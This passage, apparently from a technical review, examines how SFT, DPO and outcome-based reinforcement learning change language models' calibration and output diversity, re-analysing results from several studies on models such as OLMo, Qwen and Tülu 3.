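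When judges split 60–40 on otherwise similar pairs, DPO has a finite optimum, but it can be extreme. Reaching it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 3,300 at β = 0.05, the value Xie and colleagues used. RLHF has the same optimum. Both signals can therefore turn a modest lead into near-certainty, and this argument is no reason to expect either to be safe.

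### Outcome training on OLMo 2

Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, training it on HotpotQA questions once with the ordinary 1-or-0 reward (RLVR) and once with RLCR. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the training questions, and both from another third. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

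| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 16.4% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| After RLVR | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| After RLCR | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 49.3% | 0.20 | 0.65 |

RLVR halved ECE on HotpotQA, from 0.79 to 0.38, because accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7%, closer to the model's already high confidence. The starting model's ECE and accuracy imply an average confidence of about 95%. The trained model's confidence is nearly constant, since its ECE and Brier score are both 0.38, and a model that claimed certainty on every answer at the same accuracy would score 0.383 on both. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so confidence was already a weak guide to which answers were correct and became almost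 useless after training.

Much of the jump in accuracy probably came from the model learning to give short answers, because exact-match scoring would count a correct answer inside a full sentence as wrong. Accuracy on the other tasks rose by only 3 points. If shorter answers do explain much of the gain, the starting ECE of 0.79 is partly an artefact of the scoring. The starting model had also been through SFT, DPO and outcome training on maths, so the experiment tests further outcome training and provides little evidence about the effect of introducing it.

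RLCR reached almost the same accuracy with an ECE of 0.09. But on HotpotQA, its Brier score of 0.24 is no better than it would be if the model gave every answer 61% confidence. Most of the improvement there came from lowering confidence overall rather than from telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR was better at telling them apart on the other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.65. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was also better at this on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.69.

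The comparison may be unfair because the RLCR model was trained to state its confidence, whereas the RLVR model was asked to do so only at test time, in a sentence added after its answer. Damani and colleagues checked part of this on Qwen2.5-7B. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip that analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the RLVR model's. A separate classifier, trained to predict from the questions and the RLVR model's written solutions whether that model was right, reached an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. The solutions therefore contained signs of likely mistakes that the model's stated confidence didn't reflect.

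### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct comparison of training methods. They built one dataset from seven benchmarks in reading comprehension, common sense, news classification, maths and trivia, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on it for 1,600 steps with SFT, GRPO (using a 1-or-0 reward) or DPO. Confidence came from token probabilities, or from the "Yes"/"No" question for maths and trivia. These are averages over the seven benchmarks:

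| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues summarize this as SFT improving reliability while GRPO and DPO degraded it. GRPO and DPO did do worse than SFT, but compared with the starting model, all three methods lowered the ECE, GRPO left the AUROC unchanged, and only DPO reduced it, by 0.02. The paper attributes the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to their higher accuracy. Xie and colleagues also say that the starting model's original training ended with GRPO. GRPO may therefore have made the model's confidence less reliable before the experiment began. In that case, the result shows that SFT can repair a sharpened model, but not what a first round of GRPO does.

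The DPO arm's training pairs were based on correctness, not preference judgements. For classification questions, the chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label. For maths and trivia questions, the rejected answer was an empty string. All three arms learned from information about correctness, so the experiment compares algorithms and doesn't test the effect of human or model judgements. The maths pairs may also explain the odd fall in DPO's AUROC on grade-school maths, from 0.773 to 0.629, because they taught the model only to prefer a correct solution to an empty answer.

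The trivia results, by contrast, match the earlier derivation closely. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In the middle groups, accuracy and average confidence were as follows:

| Model | Fourth group | Fifth group | Sixth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34% right, 98% confident | 45% right, 100% confident | 59% right, 100% confident |
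| After SFT | 23% right, 31% confident | 44% right, 46% confident | 64% right, 64% confident |
| After GRPO | 30% right, 0% confident | 44% right, 1% confident | 67% right, 96% confident |
| After DPO | 27% right, 0% confident | 42% right, 29% confident | 62% right, 100% confident |

The training data included judging whether an answer was correct, and GRPO gave 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. The best policy under that reward is a firm "No" when the answer has a below 50% chance of being correct and a firm "Yes" when the chance is above 50%. The model learned almost exactly this policy. It improved on the starting model, which was already confident at 34% accuracy. The trained model gives good yes-or-no verdicts, but the probability it puts on "Yes" is not a good estimate of the chance that the answer is correct.

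The difference matters when someone wants to set a confidence threshold. Xie and colleagues let a model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was too low. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the starting model's lookup rate rose only from 25% to 31%, because few of its answers had intermediate confidence. The SFT model's rate rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, it looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy.

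### Confident errors at each stage

SFT looks much less benign in the released stages of Tülu 3. Huang and colleagues asked each checkpoint 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are percentages of all questions. The third, the wrong share, is the percentage of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the first two. First-token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are for the answer's first token.

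| Tülu 3 checkpoint (8 billion parameters) | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5 | 0.28 | 4 | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.3 | 1.16 | 8 | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3 | 2.79 | 12 | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.6 | 3.83 | 13 | 1.94 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors became almost 14 times as common between the base model and the last checkpoint, rising from 63 to 852. Confident right answers also became nearly four times as common, so part of the increase is a general rise in confidence. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure, and it roughly tripled. SFT and DPO each added about 4 percentage points to it, and RLVR added less than 2.

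RLVR did not reward trivia answers at that stage, so the last increase is a side effect in the strict sense, but it was measured only in training that followed DPO.

The two kinds of SFT taught different things, which may explain why the SFT row seems to contradict the Qwen3-4B experiment. Qwen3-4B learned from correct labels on the kinds of question in the test, including labels for its own right and wrong answers. Tülu 3 learned to imitate answers by people and stronger models, some of which presumably stated facts that Tülu 3 hadn't learned. Imitating confident answers could plausibly make a model overconfident, although neither study tests this.

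The threshold is less strict than it looks. Three tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.95 have a joint probability of only 0.86, so even if the model is well calibrated, about 14% of answers right at the threshold should be wrong. A wrong share of 13% is therefore not proof of gross overconfidence. Tülu 3's stages can still be compared with one another, because its answers stayed at about three tokens throughout.

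The study's second series, from Mistral-7B through SFT to the DPO model Zephyr, is harder to interpret because the models' answers differ in length. Confident errors went from 186 to 13 and then to 655, but the base model answered in about three tokens, the SFT model in around ten and Zephyr in thirty or forty. Confidence averaged over that many ordinary words is a poor measure of confidence in the name or date that makes the answer right. The drop after SFT also disappears at a threshold of 0.80, where the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). First-token entropy fell at both stages, from 3.15 to 1.98 to 0.70, but when a model answers in full sentences, some of that fall may reflect certainty about how to begin a sentence.

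Prompt format also accounts for much of the difference in confident errors between base and instruction-tuned models. Huang and colleagues compared base models with their released instruction-tuned versions, testing the tuned versions with both the usual chat format and a bare question. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 1,630 after tuning with the chat format, and 864 after tuning without it. For Llama 3 8B, the counts were 18, 637 and 108. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, but removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral and 85% for Llama. Even without the chat format, the tuned Mistral model made about 14 times as many confident errors as its base model, and the tuned Llama model made 6 times as many.

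Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. One set of results shows Mistral-7B's accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% after instruction tuning, but a breakdown by dataset shows it rising on both datasets. The trend across training stages agrees with the rest of the evidence, but exact multiples such as "14 times" deserve little weight.

### Before, during and after reasoning

All of these studies assign one confidence value to each answer. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and its confidence can be informative at one point and misleading at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of maths problems with three methods that did not use preferences: SFT on a larger model's correct solutions, GRPO with a 1-or-0 reward, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its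 own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities on them.

One measure of a model's confidence at each token is the average negative log probability of the k most likely next tokens. It is high when one token has most of the probability, because the others then have tiny probabilities. AUROC applies to this measure, but ECE doesn't, because the values aren't probabilities.

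One experiment tested whether a model's confidence at the first token, before any reasoning, predicted which problems it would solve by majority vote over many attempts. The average AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.594 for the starting model, 0.526 after SFT, 0.644 after distillation and 0.320 after outcome training. A value that far below 0.5 means the outcome-trained model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Its AUROC on MATH500, the largest of the four benchmarks, was 0.255. First-token confidence is weak evidence of how a model judges a problem, and it may mostly reflect how fixed the opening phrase has become. Using the outcome-trained model's first-token confidence to decide which problems to send to a stronger model would be worse than choosing at random, unless someone noticed that the signal was reversed.

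After the reasoning the order changes. Li and colleagues ranked the complete solutions to each problem by average confidence and took a majority vote among the top 10% only. For the outcome-trained model, this raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. For the SFT model it lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%, and for the distilled model from 58.5% to 53.5%. So outcome training produced the worst confidence before reasoning and the most useful confidence after it. (Half of its gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, where accuracy went from 29.3% to 40.7%. The gain on MATH500 was 3.5 points.)

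Measuring confidence during reasoning makes it possible to abandon a solution when confidence drops. At 30% of the full token budget, this raised the SFT model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%. The outcome-trained model did best at half the budget, scoring 25.1%, compared with 21.6% at the full budget and 22.9% at 30%. Li and colleagues explain that this model's confidence distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones only after the model has committed to an approach, so abandoning solutions early discards right ones too. Distillation had the reverse pattern, in which confidence was useful early on but was later higher in wrong solutions than in right ones.

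### Does post-training always harm calibration?

It doesn't, at least by ECE. In the other runs that Damani and colleagues report, ordinary outcome training changed stated confidence as follows:

| Starting model and training task | ECE, same task | AUROC, same task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
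| Qwen2.5-7B base, maths | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell on the task it trained on and rose on others, for the same reason as with OLMo 2. Training on HotpotQA raised the model's accuracy there from 39.7% to 63.0%, closer to its confidence, which was already near the maximum. On the other tasks, confidence rose but accuracy hardly changed (53.3% to 53.9%). Qwen3-8B gained little accuracy on HotpotQA, and its ECE barely changed. Testing the same checkpoints could therefore show an improvement on the training task but harm on other tasks.

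Including the two OLMo 2 comparisons, AUROC fell in six of eight cases, stayed level in one and rose in one. This is better evidence of harm than the ECE figures. However, the starting values were all between 0.53 and 0.59, so the models' stated confidence was almost useless to begin with, and they are poorly suited to revealing large damage.

A model can also get a good ECE by luck. On CommonsenseQA, all the models that started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on HotpotQA were right about 90% of the time. The RLVR model gave 85–100% confidence there, as it did everywhere else, so it appeared well calibrated. Damani and colleagues call this a spurious match. They also cite studies by Yoon and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues in which reasoning models improved their calibration by thinking for longer or examining their own reasoning. However, Mei and colleagues also found that deeper reasoning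 could make models more overconfident.

The amount of preference training seems to affect how reliable a model's confidence is. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO for ten passes over the same preference pairs. Between the first pass and the tenth, expected calibration error rose from 0.28 to 0.41 while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The drop in accuracy is too small to explain the whole increase, so confidence must have risen too. Most DPO recipes use far fewer passes, and a single pass may have little of this effect.

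A modified version of DPO stops training on a pair once the gap between its two answers reaches a ceiling, which is lower when the starting model was unsure. After ten passes over the same data, accuracy stayed at 47.6% and the model made 31% fewer confident errors than with standard DPO. Its expected calibration error (ECE) still rose from 0.28 to 0.36.

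## How much variety do outputs lose, and why?

When training raises the probability a model assigns to one answer, its other answers become rarer, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The sharpening that can spoil calibration can therefore also reduce variety. Losing wrong answers does no harm when a user wants one correct number, but the loss of variety may matter a good deal to someone who asks for ten story ideas, or who samples a hundred attempts at a hard problem and tests each one.

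### Four measures that can disagree

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over the next token, usually averaged over an answer. Suppose a 100-token solution has 20 places where the model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and it is certain everywhere else. The solution then has about a million possible wordings, all with the same meaning, and the average entropy is 0.14 (using natural logarithms). If the model instead makes one even choice between algebra and geometry and is certain of every other token, the average entropy is 20 times lower, but the two possible solutions differ in substance.

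Lexical diversity counts the different words and short phrases in a set of answers, relative to the total length. Semantic diversity compares meanings. A separate model turns each answer into a vector (an embedding), with similar texts close together, and the score is the average distance between the vectors. When Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 models write stories, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model used more varied phrasing to tell more similar stories. (Base models also tend to repeat themselves within an answer, which may explain part of the low starting figure.)

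The fourth measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right 10% of the time has a pass@16 of 81%. Pass@k rises with accuracy as well as with useful variety. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, Olmo 3's base model wrote varied programs, but most of them didn't work. Pass@16 rose from 14% in the base model to 98% in the final Instruct model, although semantic diversity fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

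### Why preference training favours the majority

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits their verdicts exactly gives answer 1 a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). For a preference share of p, the odds between the two answers become

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}\right) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

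If the reference model is equally likely to give either of the two answers and β is 0.1, a 60:40 preference produces output odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which is a 98:2 split.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result for both RLHF and DPO. They treat it as a problem in social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and that at 0.1 an 80:20 preference among raters becomes about a million to one in the model's outputs. The reward model records the minority's view accurately, but the trained model almost never expresses it. At β = 1, the outputs would split in the same proportion as the raters.

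They suggest the same applies to style, so that even if people barely care which of two synonyms a text uses, the trained model will use one of them nearly every time. Whether this happens depends on β. A 52:48 preference becomes a 69:31 split in the model's outputs at β = 0.1, which leaves plenty of variety, but about 3,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. If people have no preference between the two words, training doesn't change how often the model uses each one.

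Sometimes a model should amplify the majority preference. If four in ten hurried judges fall for the well-presented but wrong answer of 12 boxes, the model shouldn't give that answer 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. In the dataset they trained on, raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and much of that disagreement may be noise. Amplification does more harm when raters disagree because they hold different values, but a reward model trained only on their verdicts can't distinguish differences in values from mistakes.

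The proposed remedy splits the KL penalty into a reward for entropy, with weight α, and a penalty for text that is unlikely under the reference model, with weight β. At the optimum, the preference odds have the exponent 1/α instead of 1/β, so developers can keep the model close to its reference without exaggerating majority preferences. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the method gave more variety for a given loss of quality than raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model, since higher temperatures soon produced garbled words. The best results came from values of α between β and 1, because making outputs fully proportional to preferences lowered quality too much.

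The choice of preference method may matter less than this common tendency. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the same LLaMA-7B SFT checkpoint separately with PPO, DPO and two related methods, and found similar overall diversity across the four. But their overall score averages lexical and semantic measures, which can move in opposite directions, and they note that the semantic measure differed between methods. None of their models had outcome training.

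### What a correctness reward does at its optimum

Two right answers get the same reward, so the exponential in the formula is 1 and they keep the same relative probabilities, as on the pencil question. The only variety the model loses is therefore among wrong answers.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, starts from the same optimum to work out the effect on accuracy. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, the trained model solves it with probability q, where

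$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Ideal outcome training with a KL penalty would multiply every problem's odds of success by the same factor. This would raise pass@k for every k, unless the probability of success p is already 0 or 1, so the base model would never catch up. If a real base model does overtake its trained version, the cause is some difference between real training and this ideal.

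### Why real outcome training narrows more

Many runs have no KL penalty. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), for example, describes an open reproduction of large-scale reasoning training with PPO, a rule-based reward and no KL penalty. In such runs, a model that always gives the same right answer gets the same reward as one that alternates among ten right answers, so which one results depends on the course of training.

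Training tends to favour whatever is already common, because an approach that appears in four times as many samples is reinforced four times as often. Suppose a model can give a common right answer (30%), a rare right answer (7.5%) or a wrong answer (62.5%). In ordinary gradient ascent, with a separate adjustable score for each answer, a right answer's score grows at a rate proportional to its current probability. By the time accuracy reaches 97%, the odds of the common right answer over the rare one have risen from 4 to 1 to about 22 to 1. The ideal solution would have kept them at 4 to 1 at the same accuracy.

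Sampling makes this worse. With eight attempts per question, an approach with a probability of 2% appears in only 15% of groups. In the other 85%, training can't reinforce it, and other correct approaches gain probability while it loses some.

A KL penalty helps only if it is large enough, and it can preserve only the variety the reference model has. Yang trained one small maths model with penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 and saw little difference, but at either value the formula gives a right answer an enormous advantage, so the experiment doesn't show what a substantial penalty would do. If the reference model has already lost most of its variety during SFT, penalising departures from it helps keep the outputs narrow. This may be why Karouzos and colleagues recommend removing the penalty to recover variety, even though in theory it should be kept.

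### Entropy collapse

During RLVR, token entropy often falls quickly and then stays low, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that performance R and entropy H follow R = b − a·exp(H), where a and b are constants fitted to a run. Under this formula, performance improves as entropy falls, but R can't exceed b − a because entropy can't go below zero.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) derives a more general form of this law from a mathematical model in which training shifts probability among solution strategies. In this model, entropy rises at first when successful strategies start out less common than unsuccessful ones. For example, if the better of two strategies starts with a probability of 10%, raising it to 50% increases entropy from 0.33 to 0.69, and only further training reduces it.

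Liu's result is a theorem and doesn't include measurements of entropy in a language model. In the Tülu 3 checkpoints from the previous section, first-token entropy on factual questions fell least during RLVR, the last training stage, which didn't reward answers to trivia questions.

In Yang's experiment, variety fell much more on maths, the subject of the training. Across 256 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave an average of 18.2 different final answers before this training, 8.6 after SFT, and 4.0 to 4.4 after GRPO. A maths problem normally has one right answer, so nearly all the lost answers were wrong, and losing them is harmful only if the model settles on a wrong answer.

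### Does the base model win with enough attempts?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RLVR models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but fell behind when each had 256. Many researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Others said that the models needed longer training, or blamed the metric. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right numerical answer by luck. Two preprints from autumn 2026 address the dispute.

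Yang points out that both sides had accepted that the pass@k curves cross. Estimates of pass@50 and pass@51 reuse nearly all the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing. Yang instead compared each pair of models problem by problem, and counted a crossing only if the RLVR model was reliably ahead at one k and reliably behind at a larger one.

Of nine public RLVR models tested under common limits on answer length, only one met this standard, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for running several tests. Four of the nine came from the study by Yue and colleagues. The curves for all four cross visibly, but three of the crossings could be noise. Those three could still be real, because the test can miss real losses. For one of the other models, Yang estimates that it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a real loss of the expected size.

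The limit on answer length mattered as much as the statistics. Base models tend to write longer answers, and a solution that runs out of space counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for the RLVR model DeepScaleR-1.5B. There was no crossing at that limit. A crossing was visible but unreliable at 16,000 tokens, and reliable at 32,000.

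Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit. The table shows each model's lead over its starting model in percentage points.

| Model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Reliable crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, first behind between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, first behind between k = 12 and 63 |
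| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

So a crossover can happen, but doesn't always. The larger models may avoid it because of their size or because they were trained differently. All four models started from ones that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, so none was compared with a purely pretrained model.

In a controlled experiment, Yang trained a single base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with four versions of GRPO and one of SFT, then tested every version on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. At one attempt, one GRPO version led the base model by about 23 points and the SFT version led it by about 12. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did, while SFT solved 24 more. Only one of the four GRPO crossovers was reliable by the stricter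 standard, and every GRPO deficit at 4,096 attempts could have been due to chance. SFT's lead was reliable, but it had the advantage of learning from reference solutions that GRPO was not given.

### Problems that become unsolvable

The starting model for ProRL solved each of two problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. After outcome training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Yang attributes the difference to what the wrong answers looked like.

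If training sharpens the whole distribution as well as rewarding right answers, the sharpening can lower or raise accuracy, depending on how concentrated the wrong answers are. For example, suppose two problems each have one right answer with a probability of 10%. The remaining 90% goes to a single wrong answer on the first problem and is split evenly among 90 wrong answers on the second. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling reduces the right answer to about 1% on the first problem and raises it to about 53% on the second. A reward can counteract the drop on the first problem, but only when a right answer appears among the samples.

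In the competition test, DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 problems that the starting model solved at least once in 128 attempts but the trained model never solved. The reverse was true of only about a dozen. On the lost problems, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the trained models' outputs, compared with 32% on other problems of similar difficulty. In about half of the cases, that answer was already the starting model's most common mistake.

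Yang attributes this partly to groups of attempts that contain no correct answer. But under GRPO such a group provides no training signal, so the change on these problems presumably comes from training on other problems, which updates the same weights.

Some of the losses must be due to chance. If a model's success rate on a problem stays at 1 in 128, it will still fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time. Removing the lost problems makes the crossover disappear almost by definition, but Yang found that the crossover usually remained after removing the same number of hard problems chosen without looking at the trained model's results. The most convincing evidence that some losses are real comes from an earlier test of ProRL with 22 lost problems, 13 of which still had no right answer after 4,352 attempts each. On nine lost problems, the model reached the right answer only 17% of the time even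 when it started with 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

Liu's theorem shows how sharing strategies across problems can cause such losses. Suppose one method solves 70% of problems and another solves only the remaining 30%. A model that uses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of almost 100%. If training shifts the mix to 90:10, pass@1 rises to 66%, but pass@16 falls to 94% because the model rarely tries the second method on the problems that need it. Liu proves that when every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 makes the model less likely to solve at least one problem. This wouldn't happen if training updated each problem's answers separately, with exact gradients.

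The theorem that Liu says settles the dispute does so only if its assumptions hold. If one method works everywhere the others do, training can favour it without any loss. Training can also bring gains without losses if one method nearly matches the specialized methods on their own problems and does much better elsewhere. Even when training makes some problem harder, the base model is sure to overtake the trained model only if the loss falls on the hardest problems. Nobody has measured how specialized a language model's strategies are, and the two 7B models without a reliable loss are a reason not to assume that strategies are specialized.

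### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues give the fullest stage-by-stage account. They tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints of 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries, stories and contested questions of value. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt at the same temperature. The researchers removed reasoning traces and measured only the final answers. The table shows the change in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

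| Line | SFT | DPO | Final reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss in both main lines comes from SFT, which uses neither the outcome signal nor the preference signal. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of Think's SFT data, whose reasoning traces came mainly from two models. The Instruct result supports their explanation. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had kept 38% of the base model's variety, and raised that to 62%. Training on broader data restored some of the lost variety, though the switch to answers without reasoning traces may also have contributed.

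DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had less left before DPO. The two lines also used different preference pairs, so the difference in starting variety may not fully explain the gap. The final stage had small effects on average, but on grade-school maths (GSM8K) it cut the semantic diversity of Instruct's right answers from 0.137 to 0.074, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. The ideal solution would avoid this narrowing of right answers. Part of the drop reversed an increase during DPO, and the same stage left the diversity of Think's right answers unchanged at about 0.05.

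Sixteen answers from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 different answers, and sixteen from either final model contained about 1.8. The loss was largest on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity. But its answers still contradicted one another almost as much as the base model's did, according to a classifier that detects logical conflict. An embedding may place "taxes should rise" close to "taxes should fall", so low semantic diversity doesn't prove that a model always takes the same side.

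The study describes the collapse as semantic, not lexical, and this holds on ten of the 15 tasks. On the other five, including grade-school maths and both code-writing benchmarks, lexical diversity also fell in both final models.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their reasoning. On summaries of Reddit posts, this doubled semantic diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, which contradicts their claim that it recovered no variety on any task. The extra variety had little value because the summaries were much worse, beating a reference summary 13% of the time instead of 38%. Variety changed little on most other tasks.

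*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) supports the general pattern with a different measure and an older model family, OLMo 2. It shows a base model several answers to a prompt and measures how well the model predicts another one. If the answers are alike, the next one is easy to predict. The score is lowered for incoherent text, so that random noise doesn't count as variety. On the 7-billion-parameter models, the score fell at every stage from base to SFT, DPO and RLVR. The last drop looks like a side effect of RLVR, because the verifiable rewards came from maths while the test prompts were general requests, although the model had already been trained with DPO.

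### How much of the loss was errors?

A model that stops making varied mistakes will have lower semantic diversity even if its right answers are as varied as before. To separate this effect from a loss of variety in the right answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity among all 16 answers and again among only the right ones. On IFEval, the final Instruct model scored 0.195 below the base model over all answers and 0.178 below it over right answers, so 91% of the drop remained after removing the errors.

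| Benchmark | Drop remaining among right answers, as reported | Recalculated for Instruct from the published averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints) | 83.4% | 91% |
| Three maths benchmarks | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | Less than 10% | 10% |

The reported and recalculated figures roughly agree except on MBPP, where the reported figure is 38% and the recalculated one is 62%. The Think model gives 65% there, also far from 38%. Since 38 and 62 add up to 100, the study may have swapped the share due to lost errors with the share due to narrowing. A comparison of the structure of working programs supports the higher figure, with diversity on MBPP falling from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct.

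The low figure for HumanEval may understate the loss of variety. The measure requires at least two correct answers to a problem, which the base model rarely produced. Its score therefore covers only a few easy problems, where correct programs may have been alike from the start, while Instruct's score covers nearly the whole benchmark.

Variety affects how much a user gains from sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, a vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% and Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that models with more varied correct answers benefit more from voting. The correlation holds, but all correct solutions to a maths problem end in the same number, so variety among them can't change the result of a vote. The benefit more likely comes from wrong answers that differ from one another, which is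 another reason why losing varied errors isn't always an improvement.

### Did RL-Zero keep its variety by changing little?

RL-Zero's 93% looks like strong evidence that outcome training is gentle. But the RL-Zero models hadn't learned much that these tests could detect.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | HumanEval, one attempt | IFEval | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56% | 2% | 45% | 100% |
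| RL-Zero, maths | 61% | 2% | 48% | 95% |
| RL-Zero, code | 58% | 3% | 47% | 88% |
| RL-Zero, instruction-following | 50% | 1% | 60% | 99% |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 61% | 3% | 47% | 87% |
| Think, final | 93% | 88% | 79% | 38% |

The 95% and 87% are averages of the study's task-by-task scores. RL-Zero's accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 49.8% to 61.0% across runs, including two with longer training, compared with 56.0% for the base model. A model that has hardly changed will keep its variety whatever its reward. The prompts may also have failed to bring out what the models had learned. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers removed training prompts that overlapped with the pretraining data, so RL-Zero couldn't improve just by recalling solutions to those prompts.

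The general-chat run is the closest to preference training from the same base model, since a judge model presumably supplied its reward, as in the other Olmo 3 lines. It kept 87% of the variety, against 88% for the code run. On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, its answers beat the base model's in 77% of comparisons, but their semantic diversity fell by half. The code run lost almost as much variety on those requests and won only 55% of comparisons. One run per reward isn't enough to rank the rewards, so Karouzos and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that more specific rewards remove more variety. Their longer code run also kept more variety than the shorter one on all eight tasks outside maths, code and factual questions.

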